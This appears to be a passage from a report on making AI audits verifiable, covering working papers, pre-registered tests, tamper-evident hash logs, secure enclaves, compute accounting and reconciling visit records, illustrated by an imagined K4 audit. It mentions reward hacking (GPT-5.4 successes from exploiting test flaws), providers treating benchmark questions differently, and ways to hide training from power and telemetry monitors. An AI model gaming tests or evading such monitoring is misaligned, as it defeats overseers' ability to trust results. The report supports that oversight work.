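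| 16 | February 13, 10:00–17:30, remote, account audit-03 | Osei; a developer engineer until 10:30 | Final run of the hacking test in plan 5, deposited February 1. K4 build 4.2.1, filters off, 20 million tokens per task. Internet off: Osei tried to connect at 10:04 and failed. K4 solved 11 of 60 tasks. The limit in the plan is 15%. Osei did not check whether customers have build 4.2.1. |
| 17 | March 6, 14:00–14:50, video call | Osei and Brandt; head of safety | Comments on the draft report. Head of safety asked to drop three tasks as faulty. K4 had solved all three. The auditors dropped one and kept two: working paper 44. The score becomes 10 of 59. The report will give both scores. No change of scope. |

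Someone reading these entries in 2034 could tell that the auditors noticed the late change to the checklist and obtained the earlier version. They would know that the minutes are missing because the developer's general counsel refused to provide them, even after the auditors offered a compromise. They could also work out why the March call mattered. K4 solved 18% of the original tasks and 17% after the auditors dropped one, so it exceeded the 15% limit either way. If the auditors had dropped all three, K4 would have scored 8 of 57, or 14%, and passed.

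The same reader could not tell from the log whether the release manager's explanation was true. To find out, they would need to compare the two versions of the checklist, using the auditors' notes. The reasons for keeping two of the disputed tasks are in working paper 44, so a reader without access to it has to trust the auditors' judgment. Because counsel withheld the minutes, neither the log nor the papers can show whether the people at the release meeting knew K4's test results.

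The last sentence of entry 16 is awkward for the auditors, but it stops readers from assuming that the tested model was the one on sale. The entries alone can't prove that nobody rewrote them in April or left out a visit. Proving that requires the technical protections and comparisons with other records that later sections describe.

### Working papers in financial auditing

Financial auditors have followed detailed rules for working papers since 2004. The rules are in *AS 1215*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to oversee the auditors of listed companies. AS 1215 doesn't automatically apply to audits of AI developers, but Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any, and AS 1215 is the obvious place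 to look for what that phrase means for working papers.

Above all, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand the work from the file. The file must show what the auditors did, when and how extensively they did it, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. "Experienced" means that the person understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. For an AI developer, that person would need to know how companies train and test models, but not how this particular company does it.

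Before signing the report, an audit team can check whether its file is complete by giving it to a colleague who had no part in the audit. If the colleague has to ask the auditors why they accepted a test result, the file is incomplete.

Auditors must identify the items they inspected, so that someone else can find them. The standard's example is a sample of every 40th sales invoice, starting with number 452. An AI auditor checking safety alerts could write "every 50th alert in March, starting with the 12th". For significant contracts, the file should contain copies or abstracts.

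The file also has to include information that contradicts the auditor's conclusion on a significant issue. If an engineer said that staff often signed reviews after the launch, and the auditor concluded that they didn't, the papers must contain the engineer's statement and what the auditor did about it. A team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should record the disagreement. The auditors then collect the significant findings in one "engagement completion document", which a reviewer can read first.

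Auditors must finish the work and the supervisors' reviews before they release the report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file, down from 45. The SEC, the federal regulator that approves the PCAOB's standards, calls this deadline the "documentation completion date". Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter period leaves less opportunity for improper changes, and that electronic papers have made assembly faster.

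The 14-day limit already applies to firms that issued audit reports on more than 100 companies in 2024, for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. For other firms, it applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The limit would suit Illinois audits well because the developer has 30 days to publish the redacted report. An auditor who closed the file within 14 days of delivering the report would often finish before the public had read it and started asking questions.

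After the file closes, auditors may add to it but not remove anything. Each addition needs a date, the name of the person who prepared it and a reason. If Osei realised in May that she had forgotten to file her notes on the faulty task, she could add them, but a reader would see that she had added them late and could give them less weight.

If an auditor discovers after the deadline that the file doesn't show whether they did an important piece of work, they must demonstrate with other persuasive evidence that they did it. An oral explanation alone isn't enough. If they can't demonstrate this, they must follow a separate standard on repairing a deficient audit.

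Auditors keep the file for seven years from the date they allow the company to use the report, or longer if the law requires it, as California will for registered AI auditors. If they don't finish the audit, the seven years start on the day they stop. This second rule would also be useful for AI audits, because an auditor who resigns over a refusal may have the most important papers.

Amendments to AS 1215 take effect on December 15, 2026, but according to the PCAOB they affect only the paragraphs on missing documentation and on central files for matters such as independence. The main change is a reference to the renamed standard on deficient audits. Separately, the PCAOB voted to shorten the retention period for records of a firm's quality-control system from seven years to five, subject to SEC approval. Firms must still keep working papers from individual audits for seven years.

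AI audits also need a record of everything that went into and came out of the model during a test, which AS 1215 doesn't mention. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep this record because average scores are not enough to check a result. If another AI model graded the answers, its log belongs in the file too. With these records, an auditor could discover that K4 "solved" a task by finding the answer in a file that someone had left on the test computer.

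### Writing down the tests before the results

Pre-registration means writing down the tests and the pass marks before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers do this so that they can't run a trial and then choose whichever measure makes the drug look best. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registering the questions, measurements and criteria for success in AI audits.

In the specimen, plan 5 fixed the 60 tasks, the token budget and the 15% limit on February 1, twelve days before the test. If the final report had given a limit of 20%, anyone with the deposited plan could have seen that someone raised it after K4 scored 18%. Without the plan, a reader would have had no reason to doubt that the limit had always been 20%.

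A plan should also fix the number of runs, because models give different answers each time. If a model has a 30% chance of staying under the limit in any one run, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five runs stays under it is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A developer or auditor who could choose which of the five runs to report could usually report a pass.

Disputes over faulty tasks are harder to anticipate. The head of safety in entry 17 had a reason to look for faults only in tasks that K4 had solved. The plan could have required someone who hadn't seen the scores to check all 60 tasks. If that person had found one faulty task that K4 solved and two that it failed, the score would have been 10 of 57 (17.5%), slightly worse for the developer than the auditors' 17%.

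An auditor is sometimes right to change an analysis after seeing the results. METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to OpenAI, the first estimate was roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. Keeping the 13-hour figure just to stick to a plan would have misled readers. Pre-registration allows such corrections, but the auditor has to record the old result, the new one and the reason for the change.

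Auditors also need freedom to experiment, since a badly worded instruction can make a capable model look weak. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that evaluators try out instructions on a handful of test questions, refine them on perhaps 70 to 80 percent of the total, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final test. The plan can fix this split and the scoring without fixing the wording of the instructions. Open-ended attempts to find unexpected problems also belong in an audit, but the auditor should label them as exploration.

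The auditor should deposit the plan with someone outside both organisations, and keep the test questions from the developer so that it can't prepare the model for them. These steps don't prevent an auditor who has read the developer's own test results from setting a pass mark that the model is sure to meet, so the plan should also list the results the auditor had seen before writing it.

The same method works for checking documents. Before opening the release records, the auditor can write down how many releases to examine, what would count as a missing review, and the definitions both sides have agreed on.

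### When the developer forbids notes and copies

All of this depends on auditors being able to make and keep records. The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to restrict both, and the effects depend on which restriction the developer chooses.

A ban on removing papers is the least harmful restriction, because the auditor can still take full notes and consult them in the building, though they may have trouble getting back in after the contract ends. Under a ban on copying, the auditor can describe a document but may be unable to prove what it said if the developer later produces a different version.

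A ban on notes is much worse, because the auditors in entry 14 would have left the reading room with only their memory that the checklist changed on June 2. If one of them later remembered the date as May 28, two days before the release, the audit would no longer show that the checklist changed after the release. An outsider also could not follow the work from the file, which is the central test in AS 1215.

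The Illinois Act therefore supports two conflicting readings. An auditor can argue that a total ban on notes makes it impossible to follow accepted auditing standards, as the Act requires. A developer can reply that the Act expressly permits restrictions on note-taking, and that a specific permission should outweigh a general phrase. The most natural way to respect both provisions is to let the auditor write full notes but control where they go. No court has settled the point, because the first audits under the Act are more than a year away.

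The two sides could control the notes in three ways.

| Arrangement | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed papers on the developer's premises | The auditor leaves notes and copies in a safe or encrypted drive that the developer can't open alone | Secrets stay in the building | The developer controls the building and could delay access or lose the papers |
| Index kept by the auditor | The auditor takes away a list of each document's number, version, date and length, and the conclusion it supports | The list reveals very little | It identifies what the auditor read but doesn't preserve the contents |
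| Copy held by a third party | An independent custodian stores an encrypted copy that it can't read | The papers survive a dispute, a fire or a bankruptcy | Thieves have another target, and someone has to pay the custodian |

Sealed papers alone are least reliable in a dispute with the developer, because an auditor accused of making things up would have to ask the developer for the evidence. An index makes it harder for the developer to substitute another document, especially if the index includes a digital fingerprint of each file. But if the developer destroys the original, the index can prove only that a document is missing.

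Financial auditing has a partial precedent. When several offices or firms work on one audit, the PCAOB lets whoever did the work keep the detailed papers, as long as the office that signs the report can access them. Before it releases the report, the signing office must obtain and keep a core set, including the significant findings, any evidence that contradicts the conclusions and a list of weaknesses in the company's controls. Leaving papers with the company under audit is riskier than leaving them with other auditors, so an AI auditor has even more reason to insist on keeping a core set.

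The best arrangement is probably to split the records among the auditor, a third party and the developer. The auditor would keep the log, the index and a core set of papers written to reveal no trade secrets. The third party would hold an encrypted copy of most other papers, including interview notes and summaries of minutes. Details of a model's design and transcripts about pathogens would stay sealed on the developer's premises, where a leak is less likely. The audit file doesn't need to contain model weights, because the version number and a fingerprint are enough to identify them.

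### Who holds the papers and who may read them

The custodian could be a law firm, a company that specialises in holding documents for others, or a public body. It shouldn't also work for the developer. Opening the encrypted copy could require any two of three keys, held by the auditor, the developer and an independent mediator. The developer then couldn't block access by itself, and a careless or dishonest auditor couldn't leak the file without a second key.

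The developer should receive the index and a copy of the log that conceals the identities of confidential interviewees. Like the access records, these should go only to a separate security team until the fieldwork ends. The developer should not receive the working papers, which contain confidential interviews and test questions.

The PCAOB lists supervisors, outside inspectors and the next year's auditor among the possible readers of financial working papers. A new auditor of an AI developer would similarly need the old papers to check whether the company had fixed last year's problems. Brundage and colleagues propose letting an oversight body inspect the audit itself at AAL-3 and above. The contract should give all these readers access under the same confidentiality rules as the original team, and the custodian should log who opened the file, when and why.

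Auditors who work on the developer's computers, as Transluce's do at OpenAI, could lose their notes when the developer closes their account. They should send the log and index to their own organisation at the end of each working day. The developer can screen the transfer for secrets, but it should have to do so within a fixed time and log anything it removes.

The custodian must keep the papers for the longest retention period that applies. The developer or auditor should pay the custodian for the whole period in advance, so that neither can get rid of the papers by not paying a bill.

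## Proving that the records are genuine

A tamper-evident log lets auditors prove that they haven't altered their records, because anyone who checks it will notice a later change or deletion. Suppose the developer in the K4 audit later accuses the auditors of rewriting entry 15, which records its general counsel's refusal to supply the minutes. The auditors could use such a log to prove that they left the entry alone, but they couldn't prove it if the log were an ordinary document on their computer.

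### Fingerprints that depend on each other

A cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same code, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its code, or to make a second file with the same code. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character code whether the file is a one-line log entry or the weights of a large model.

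Storing a fingerprint next to each entry isn't enough, because a forger could replace both. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint together:

h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1))

H is the hash function, and h_i is the fingerprint of entry i. The table uses three entries from the specimen log, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters.

| Entry | What the computer hashes | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone alters entry 15 |
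|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Reading of the checklist, plus the fingerprint of entry 13 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 15 | Refusal of the minutes, plus the fingerprint of entry 14 | 2b90 | 91fa |
| 16 | Hacking test, plus the fingerprint of entry 15 | e45d | 08c3 |

If someone changes "refused" to "supplied" in entry 15, the entry's fingerprint becomes 91fa, which doesn't match the stored 2b90. If the forger replaces 2b90 with 91fa, entry 16's fingerprint becomes 08c3 instead of e45d. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every fingerprint from entry 15 to the end of the log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working chain for AI records, with a program that recalculates it from the start and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

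An auditor who makes a mistake in such a log can't change the entry unnoticed, so they add a new entry that corrects it. Redaction takes some planning, because blacking out a name changes the entry so that it no longer matches its fingerprint. To avoid this, the auditor can hash each field separately and build the entry's fingerprint from the results. A reader who receives the hash of a name instead of the name can still check the rest of the entry. But if only 40 employees could have given the interview, the reader could hash all 40 names and see which one matches. To prevent this, the auditor adds a long, secret random number to each field before hashing it.

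### Proving one entry without showing the rest

With a simple chain, a regulator who wants to check only entry 15 also needs to see later entries, which may be confidential. The regulator has to recalculate every fingerprint after entry 15 to connect it to the latest one.

A hash tree lets an auditor prove that an entry is in the log without handing over the other entries. The computer hashes each entry to produce a fingerprint, joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, is left. With four entries, A to D, it hashes the fingerprints of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes the two results together. To prove that C is in the log, the auditor hands over C, the fingerprint of D and the joint fingerprint of A and B. The regulator calculates the root from these and checks that it matches the published one.

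Combining fingerprints in pairs reduces a log of 1,024 entries to 512 fingerprints, then 256, and to a single root after ten rounds, because 2^10 = 1,024. Proving that one entry is in the log requires one neighbouring fingerprint from each round, ten in all, and the other 1,023 entries stay private. Doubling the log adds one fingerprint to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs about 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

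Trees also make it quick to check that a growing log still contains all its old entries. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* gives the example of a log that grows from four entries to seven. Someone who kept the old root needs only one more fingerprint, covering the three new entries, to confirm that the first four are unchanged. A regulator who kept February's root could run the same check in June without reading any entries.

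### Lodging the latest fingerprint with outsiders

Neither a chain nor a tree stops a forger who holds the only copy. If the auditors alone had the K4 log, they could change entry 15, recalculate everything after it in a moment, and present a log that passes every check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges this weakness in the system's log. It adds that the log's keeper could also delete the most recent entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says that the protection of Amazon's cloud logs likewise depends on trusting Amazon, so it fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

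The remedy is to send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to outsiders at the end of each day. One recipient can be a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The service receives only the fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the audit. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea of linking hashes to prove dates to the researchers Haber and Stornetta.

If the auditors had deposited a fingerprint on the evening of February 12, any later change to entry 15 would conflict with it. The timestamp proves that the entry existed by then, but not that anyone wrote it on the day of the events. An auditor who deposits fingerprints once a month could rewrite up to a month of entries, so daily deposits are much better. The developer should also receive the fingerprint, so that it has its own evidence if the auditors change anything.

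The web already works this way. When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate, in which an approved company vouches that an encryption key belongs to that site. A careless or hacked company could issue a certificate to an impostor, so under a system called Certificate Transparency, these companies submit certificates to public logs run by independent organisations. Each log replies with a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two timestamps. Monitoring services check the logs and warn website owners about certificates they didn't request. By Certificate Transparency's own count, the logs have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

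Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, which gives companies a strong reason to take part. Regulators, insurers or large customers could create the same incentive by rejecting audit reports whose logs have no outside timestamps. They should also compare the fingerprints they receive. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions to different people, and an auditor could do the same by sending one fingerprint to the developer and another to the regulator.

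Unlike certificates, audit entries are not public, which limits the comparison. A website owner can recognise a false certificate by reading it, but a witness who holds only the fingerprint of an audit entry cannot tell what the entry contains.

### An unchanged entry can still be false

A hash chain proves that an entry hasn't changed since the auditor recorded its hash, but it doesn't prove that the entry was accurate. If Irregular's staff had mistakenly written "internet off" in such a log, the chain would have preserved the error.

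A valid chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. If an auditor never enters a visit, no link is broken, so finding the omission requires other records. Test results can be incomplete in the same way. Trask and colleagues cite an AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one. Hashing the winning score would not have revealed the other 26 versions.

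### Matching the tested model to the one on sale

Osei noted in entry 16 that she had not checked whether customers have build 4.2.1 of K4. She could check by watching an engineer calculate the fingerprint of the weights on the test machine and again on a server that answers customers. She should choose the server at random, so that the developer can't prepare one in advance. She also needs the fingerprints of the filters, the standing instructions and the software that runs the model, because a model with the same weights can behave very differently with a filter switched off.

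Matching fingerprints prove that the files are identical, but a mismatch is harder to interpret. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost the same. The auditor then has to test the compressed version or find evidence that the difference doesn't matter.

An auditor without access to the servers can compare answers instead. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows, where different models tend to disagree. In a test across 16 services, the method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. In simulations, it caught 95% of cases in which a service sent 15% of requests to a substitute model.

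These substitutions mostly matter to customers who pay for an expensive model and get a cheap one. An auditor has to worry about subtler changes, such as a little extra training after the safety review, which might leave the model's knowledge almost untouched. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that differences between related models can be slight, and that a provider can hide them by changing its prompts or editing the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that an honest company may run a model with different settings from the auditor's copy, which can look like substitution. A provider can also recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently from ordinary requests, a trick that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) included in its tests. Comparing answers can therefore give an auditor good reason to inspect the files,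 but it is a poor substitute for that inspection.

### Letting the hardware sign the result

Secure enclaves can produce this evidence without anyone watching an engineer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which an enclave runs the test, much as in the double-blind pilot, and then signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model, test code and questions to the result. The statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave checks that its fingerprint matches the audited one and stops if it doesn't. The customer receives a signed statement with each answer.

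The second enclave's check would settle the question that Osei left open, but only if the developer serves its customers from enclaves, which is becoming possible. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that a Microsoft service already publishes the approved versions of the model, software and standing instructions, and that Anthropic has published its own technical approach.

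A signed fingerprint of the enclave's software is useful only if outsiders can rebuild the program from public code and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise, as Trask and colleagues explain, they know that some fixed program ran but not what it does. In their pilot with Google, outsiders could not reproduce the operating system exactly because its build process used private keys. The auditor should also send the enclave a fresh random number to include in its signed statement, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new.

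Where the machine is kept also matters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that manufacturers have kept enclaves fast partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. This is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre, but a developer that hosts its own audit has physical access to the machine. Hosting the audit in a neutral company's data centre would be safer.

Costs have fallen sharply, mainly because enclaves now work with the graphics chips that run large models.

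| Source | What ran in the enclave | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | A small model on ordinary processors | 2.2 times the price of the same processors without an enclave, and about 48 times the price of a graphics chip |
| *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* | Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on graphics chips | Under 7% for the smaller model, almost nothing for the larger |
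| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Large models answering requests on up to eight chips | About 1–3%, or 30–40% with a poor configuration |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip. (Their headline figure of 21.7 times compares the two kinds of chip without an enclave.) A test that generated a million tokens would cost $58, a trivial part of a $300,000 audit. But at 1.84 tokens a second, the test would take more than six days on one machine, compared with about 80 minutes on the graphics chip.

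Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured speed and assumed the enclaves were secure. Their results show that enclaves can now cover several graphics chips, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said in April 2026 was not yet possible. However, they used a single machine, and a frontier training run can use thousands of chips. For tests of finished models, Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

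Auditors can also check computations without special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says such proofs take too much computation for everyday use. It proposes that the company commit to a record of its work before the auditor picks random parts to recompute. If 10% of the parts were false, 22 random checks would catch at least one about 90% of the time (1 − 0.9^22). If only one part in a thousand were false, the same number of checks would usually find nothing wrong.

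### Using computing records to look for hidden training

An enclave can prove what ran inside it but not what ran on the company's other machines. To check those, the auditor has to compare the company's total computing capacity with its declared jobs, a method that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls compute accounting.

In practice, a developer's records won't exactly match its chip use, and small gaps matter in a large company. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and its records account for 95% of a year's use. The remaining 5% could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 200,000 chips, the gap would also exceed the American states' threshold of 10^26.

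The auditor also has to check that the declared jobs are real. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that some of them be rerun in a data centre that both sides trust. Few such data centres exist, so researchers have been looking for physical evidence that is harder to fake than a usage record.

A power meter alone is a weak check on a company's computing records because it measures total energy, and the energy needed for each operation varies. A company could do its declared work unusually efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated that a meter on an NVIDIA A100 chip could miss hidden work equal to as much as 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format.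 They also demonstrated a way to hide work equal to 0.41 times the declared capacity. Under their strictest assumptions the limit fell to 0.059, but these include knowing the chip's clock speed, which no inspector can yet verify.

Patterns in the current a chip draws reveal more about its work than the total does. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to one chip's power supply and trained a program to recognize the chip's declared work. The program found all 188 episodes of training hidden among that work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

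The weak point was the recording of normal work, part of which set the program's alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to that part, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training. It showed no sign of a fault and still detected training that ran openly, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

Built-in usage counters are easier to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip, though accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. The method assumes that the company can't alter the counters, and according to Kimpson and colleagues, the protected hardware this requires doesn't exist yet. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre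 Power* (2026) also found that jobs imitating the rhythm of training were almost always mistaken for training, so a company could overwhelm inspectors with decoys.

Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would hash all data entering and leaving a data centre for later checks. This would make it harder to move a secretly trained model out unnoticed, but it would not stop the training itself.

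None of these methods is ready for a routine audit. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most such methods needed years of development, and the 2026 experiments mostly cover single chips or small groups of chips. Ruling out a hidden run remains a task for the two highest assurance levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4.

In 2028, auditors in Illinois can ask the developer to deposit a cryptographic hash of its computing records with an outside party each day from the start of the year, and later compare those records with electricity bills and cloud invoices. This would expose careless bookkeeping and records altered before the audit, but not a company that had falsified its usage records from the first day and kept the bills consistent with them.

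## Finding visits that were never recorded

A tamper-evident log can't reveal a visit that the auditor never entered, so anyone who suspects one has to search other records. The search can succeed if the people hiding the visit don't control all of those records. If they do, nobody can be sure of finding the visit.

A missing visit can change the meaning of the rest of the log. Suppose an auditor agrees to drop a test from the results after a recorded call with the developer. A reader would think differently about that decision if they knew the auditor and developer had also met privately two weeks earlier.

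### Three ways a list of visits can be wrong

| What happened | Who might want this | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A visit took place, but nobody logged it | An auditor who negotiated the findings in private, or a developer that wants to deny what the auditor asked for | A ten-minute call that nobody thought of as a visit |
| The log contains a visit that never took place | An auditor who charges by the day or skipped a random check, or a developer that wants to advertise 12 surprise visits | A cancelled appointment copied from a calendar, or a wrong date |
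| Someone recorded a visit privately and did not disclose the record | A developer that gives a regulator a shortened visitor list, or an auditor who keeps an awkward meeting out of the official file | A record in a system that nobody thought to search, or a lawyer's mistaken belief that it was confidential |

The auditor keeps the log, so the developer can't delete entries from it. But the developer can leave a visit out of its own records and then claim the auditor never came.

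An investigator looks for unlogged visits by starting with door records and similar traces and checking them against the log, and for invented visits by starting with the log and checking its entries against the traces. A privately recorded visit may appear in neither place, so the investigator has to ask what other records exist and may need legal powers or a helpful employee to get them.

### Documented cases from other industries

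Official investigations in other industries have found all three problems, though some of the records concerned inspections or repairs by a company's own staff.

Inspectors have often reported inspections they didn't carry out. On March 1, 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire compared an operator's log with security's card-key records. According to the NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992), the operator had marked areas as satisfactory, although the door records indicated that nobody had entered some of them. Checks at other plants found false entries at Millstone and Oyster Creek but none at Haddam Neck. The NRC warned every American nuclear plant within eight weeks of the Seabrook discovery, then had its inspectors investigate nationwide. In October 1993, it reported in *Verification of Plant Records* that door records and logs disagreed at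 least once at about 30 sites.

In New Orleans, journalists discovered missed building inspections before the city's auditors did. Early in 2020, a television station and a newspaper compared GPS data from inspectors' vehicles with the inspectors' reports and found that inspectors had failed to turn up 20% of the time, according to the New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General’s report shows building safety inspections lacking* (2022). The office's *Department of Safety & Permits Inspections Audit* (2022) found the same rate in a sample from April 2019 to March 2020, but it came out more than two and a half years after the journalists' investigation. It also found that inspectors had spent ten minutes or less on 40% of the inspections reviewed. Private inspectors can misbehave too. The office's *Safety and Permits Review* (2025) lists 19 investigations since 2013 that led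 to action against city employees or outside inspectors, although these covered fraud, waste and abuse in general.

Investigators found unrecorded work at Boeing only after an accident. On January 5, 2024, a panel filling an unused exit came off a Boeing 737 in flight. Workers had opened the panel in September 2023 so that contractors could repair rivets, and someone had closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had created the removal record that Boeing's rules required, which would have led to an inspection. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), using text messages, photographs, timecards and badge logs. It established that the panel was open by 10:53 on September 18 and closed by about 18:39 the next day, but never learned who opened or closed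 it.

Regulators also lose track of their own visits. In 2004, a team at the SEC examined the firm of Bernard Madoff, who was running a multibillion-dollar fraud, but didn't record the examination in the agency's tracking system. The team's unit regularly skipped this step, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). A second SEC office began its own examination and learned about the first from Madoff in May 2005.

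The best-known case of private records comes from the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners in April 2010. Investigators from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) found that the mine's operator had recorded some hazards in its internal production books but left them out of the official book that inspectors and miners could read. Safety+Health's *MSHA* reports that an agency official described the two sets of books at a public briefing on June 29, 2011, and cited three dates on which they differed. Keeping a second book was legal, but the law required the company to list hazardous conditions in the official one. An AI developer may likewise have good reasons to keep private notes on an audit, but it should not leave visits out of the list it gives a regulator.

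We can't estimate from these cases how often concealment succeeds, because successful concealment never reaches an official report. But the cases show that simple comparisons work. At Seabrook and in New Orleans, someone compared a log with a location record that the people who wrote the log didn't control.

### Traces a visit leaves in other records

Companies create many records for security, billing or convenience that also reveal when an auditor was there.

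| Record | What it can show | Who usually controls it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door badges | Who entered an area, and when | Developer, or the landlord of a shared building | Anyone who follows a colleague through the door |
| Visitor system | Name, host and arrival time | Developer or landlord | Auditors with permanent badges |
| Accounts and access keys | Logins, devices and files opened | Developer | Conversations, and files on someone else's screen |
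| Network and computing use | Remote connections and tests run on a model | Developer, or the cloud company it rents from | Interviews and reading on paper |
| Invoices | Days charged and expenses | Auditor and developer, with payments at their banks | Unpaid work, and visits hidden in a fixed fee |
| Calendars | Planned meetings and who was invited | Each participant's employer | Meetings arranged by phone, and cancellations |
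| Travel | Flights, hotels and taxis | Airlines, hotels and card companies | Local auditors and remote visits |

An access key is a code that lets a program use a model without a person logging in. If a model received 5,000 questions through the auditor's key on a day with no log entry, a person or a scheduled program used the auditor's access that day.

Records held by outsiders are the most useful because neither party can easily alter them. Madoff's statements to one client fund listed 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies on January 26, 2005, but his firm's account at the central securities depository held only 90,200 of those shares. The SEC Office of Inspector General concluded that comparing trading claims with outside data would probably have led examiners to the fraud, but neither examination team obtained such data. The 2004 team drafted a letter requesting trading data from another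 outside body but never sent it.

The audit contract can require both parties to keep receipts and to let the airline or cloud company confirm them, since an AI auditor can't demand records from an airline. The contract should also set retention periods, because many of these records aren't kept for long. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days, so the September recordings were gone by the time of the January accident.

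Auditors who work permanently at a developer are harder to trace. A Boeing executive told the NTSB that employees typically badged into areas outside their usual workplace, but not into their normal work area. For permanent auditors, such as METR's team at Anthropic, records of account use and meeting attendance are therefore much more informative than badge records.

### Reconciling the records step by step

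Reconciliation compares the audit log with these other records. Someone outside both the audit team and the teams under audit, such as the independent custodian of the working papers, should do it, because a person who works for either side may be tempted to explain away an embarrassing mismatch.

1. **Define a visit.** The two sides decide how to count visits before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise, an auditor who goes out for lunch could have two visits in the badge system and one in the log.
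2. **Collect the records.** Each record's keeper sends a complete copy directly to the reconciler, including cancelled and deleted entries. The reconciler does not reveal which dates look suspicious.
3. **Put them in the same form.** Each line needs a name, a start and end time, a place or account, and a source. The reconciler replaces badge numbers with names and converts all times to one time zone.
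4. **Match the entries.** Small differences are normal. An auditor might pass reception at 9:28 for a visit that the log dates from 9:40.
5. **List what is left over.** This includes traces with no log entry and log entries with no trace.
6. **Look for ordinary explanations.** The reconciler first checks for technical causes, such as a wrong clock or a borrowed badge, and then questions the people involved separately.
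7. **Correct the log.** The auditor adds missing visits as new, dated entries. The reconciler keeps a list of mismatches that nobody could explain.

In the imaginary K4 audit, the log has no visits between entry 16, dated February 13, and entry 17, dated March 6. Suppose the badge system shows that Brandt was in the developer's office from 16:10 to 17:20 on February 22. The reconciler finds that Brandt's badge was not on loan and that the head of safety's calendar lists a meeting called "K4 tasks" that afternoon. Brandt says it was an informal chat.

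The chat was still a visit, and it matters because the head of safety probably discussed three tasks from K4's hacking test with one of the auditors. Twelve days later, in entry 17, the head of safety asked the auditors to drop those tasks, and they dropped one. Brandt has to add the chat to the log, where the date of the new entry will show that it was recorded late.

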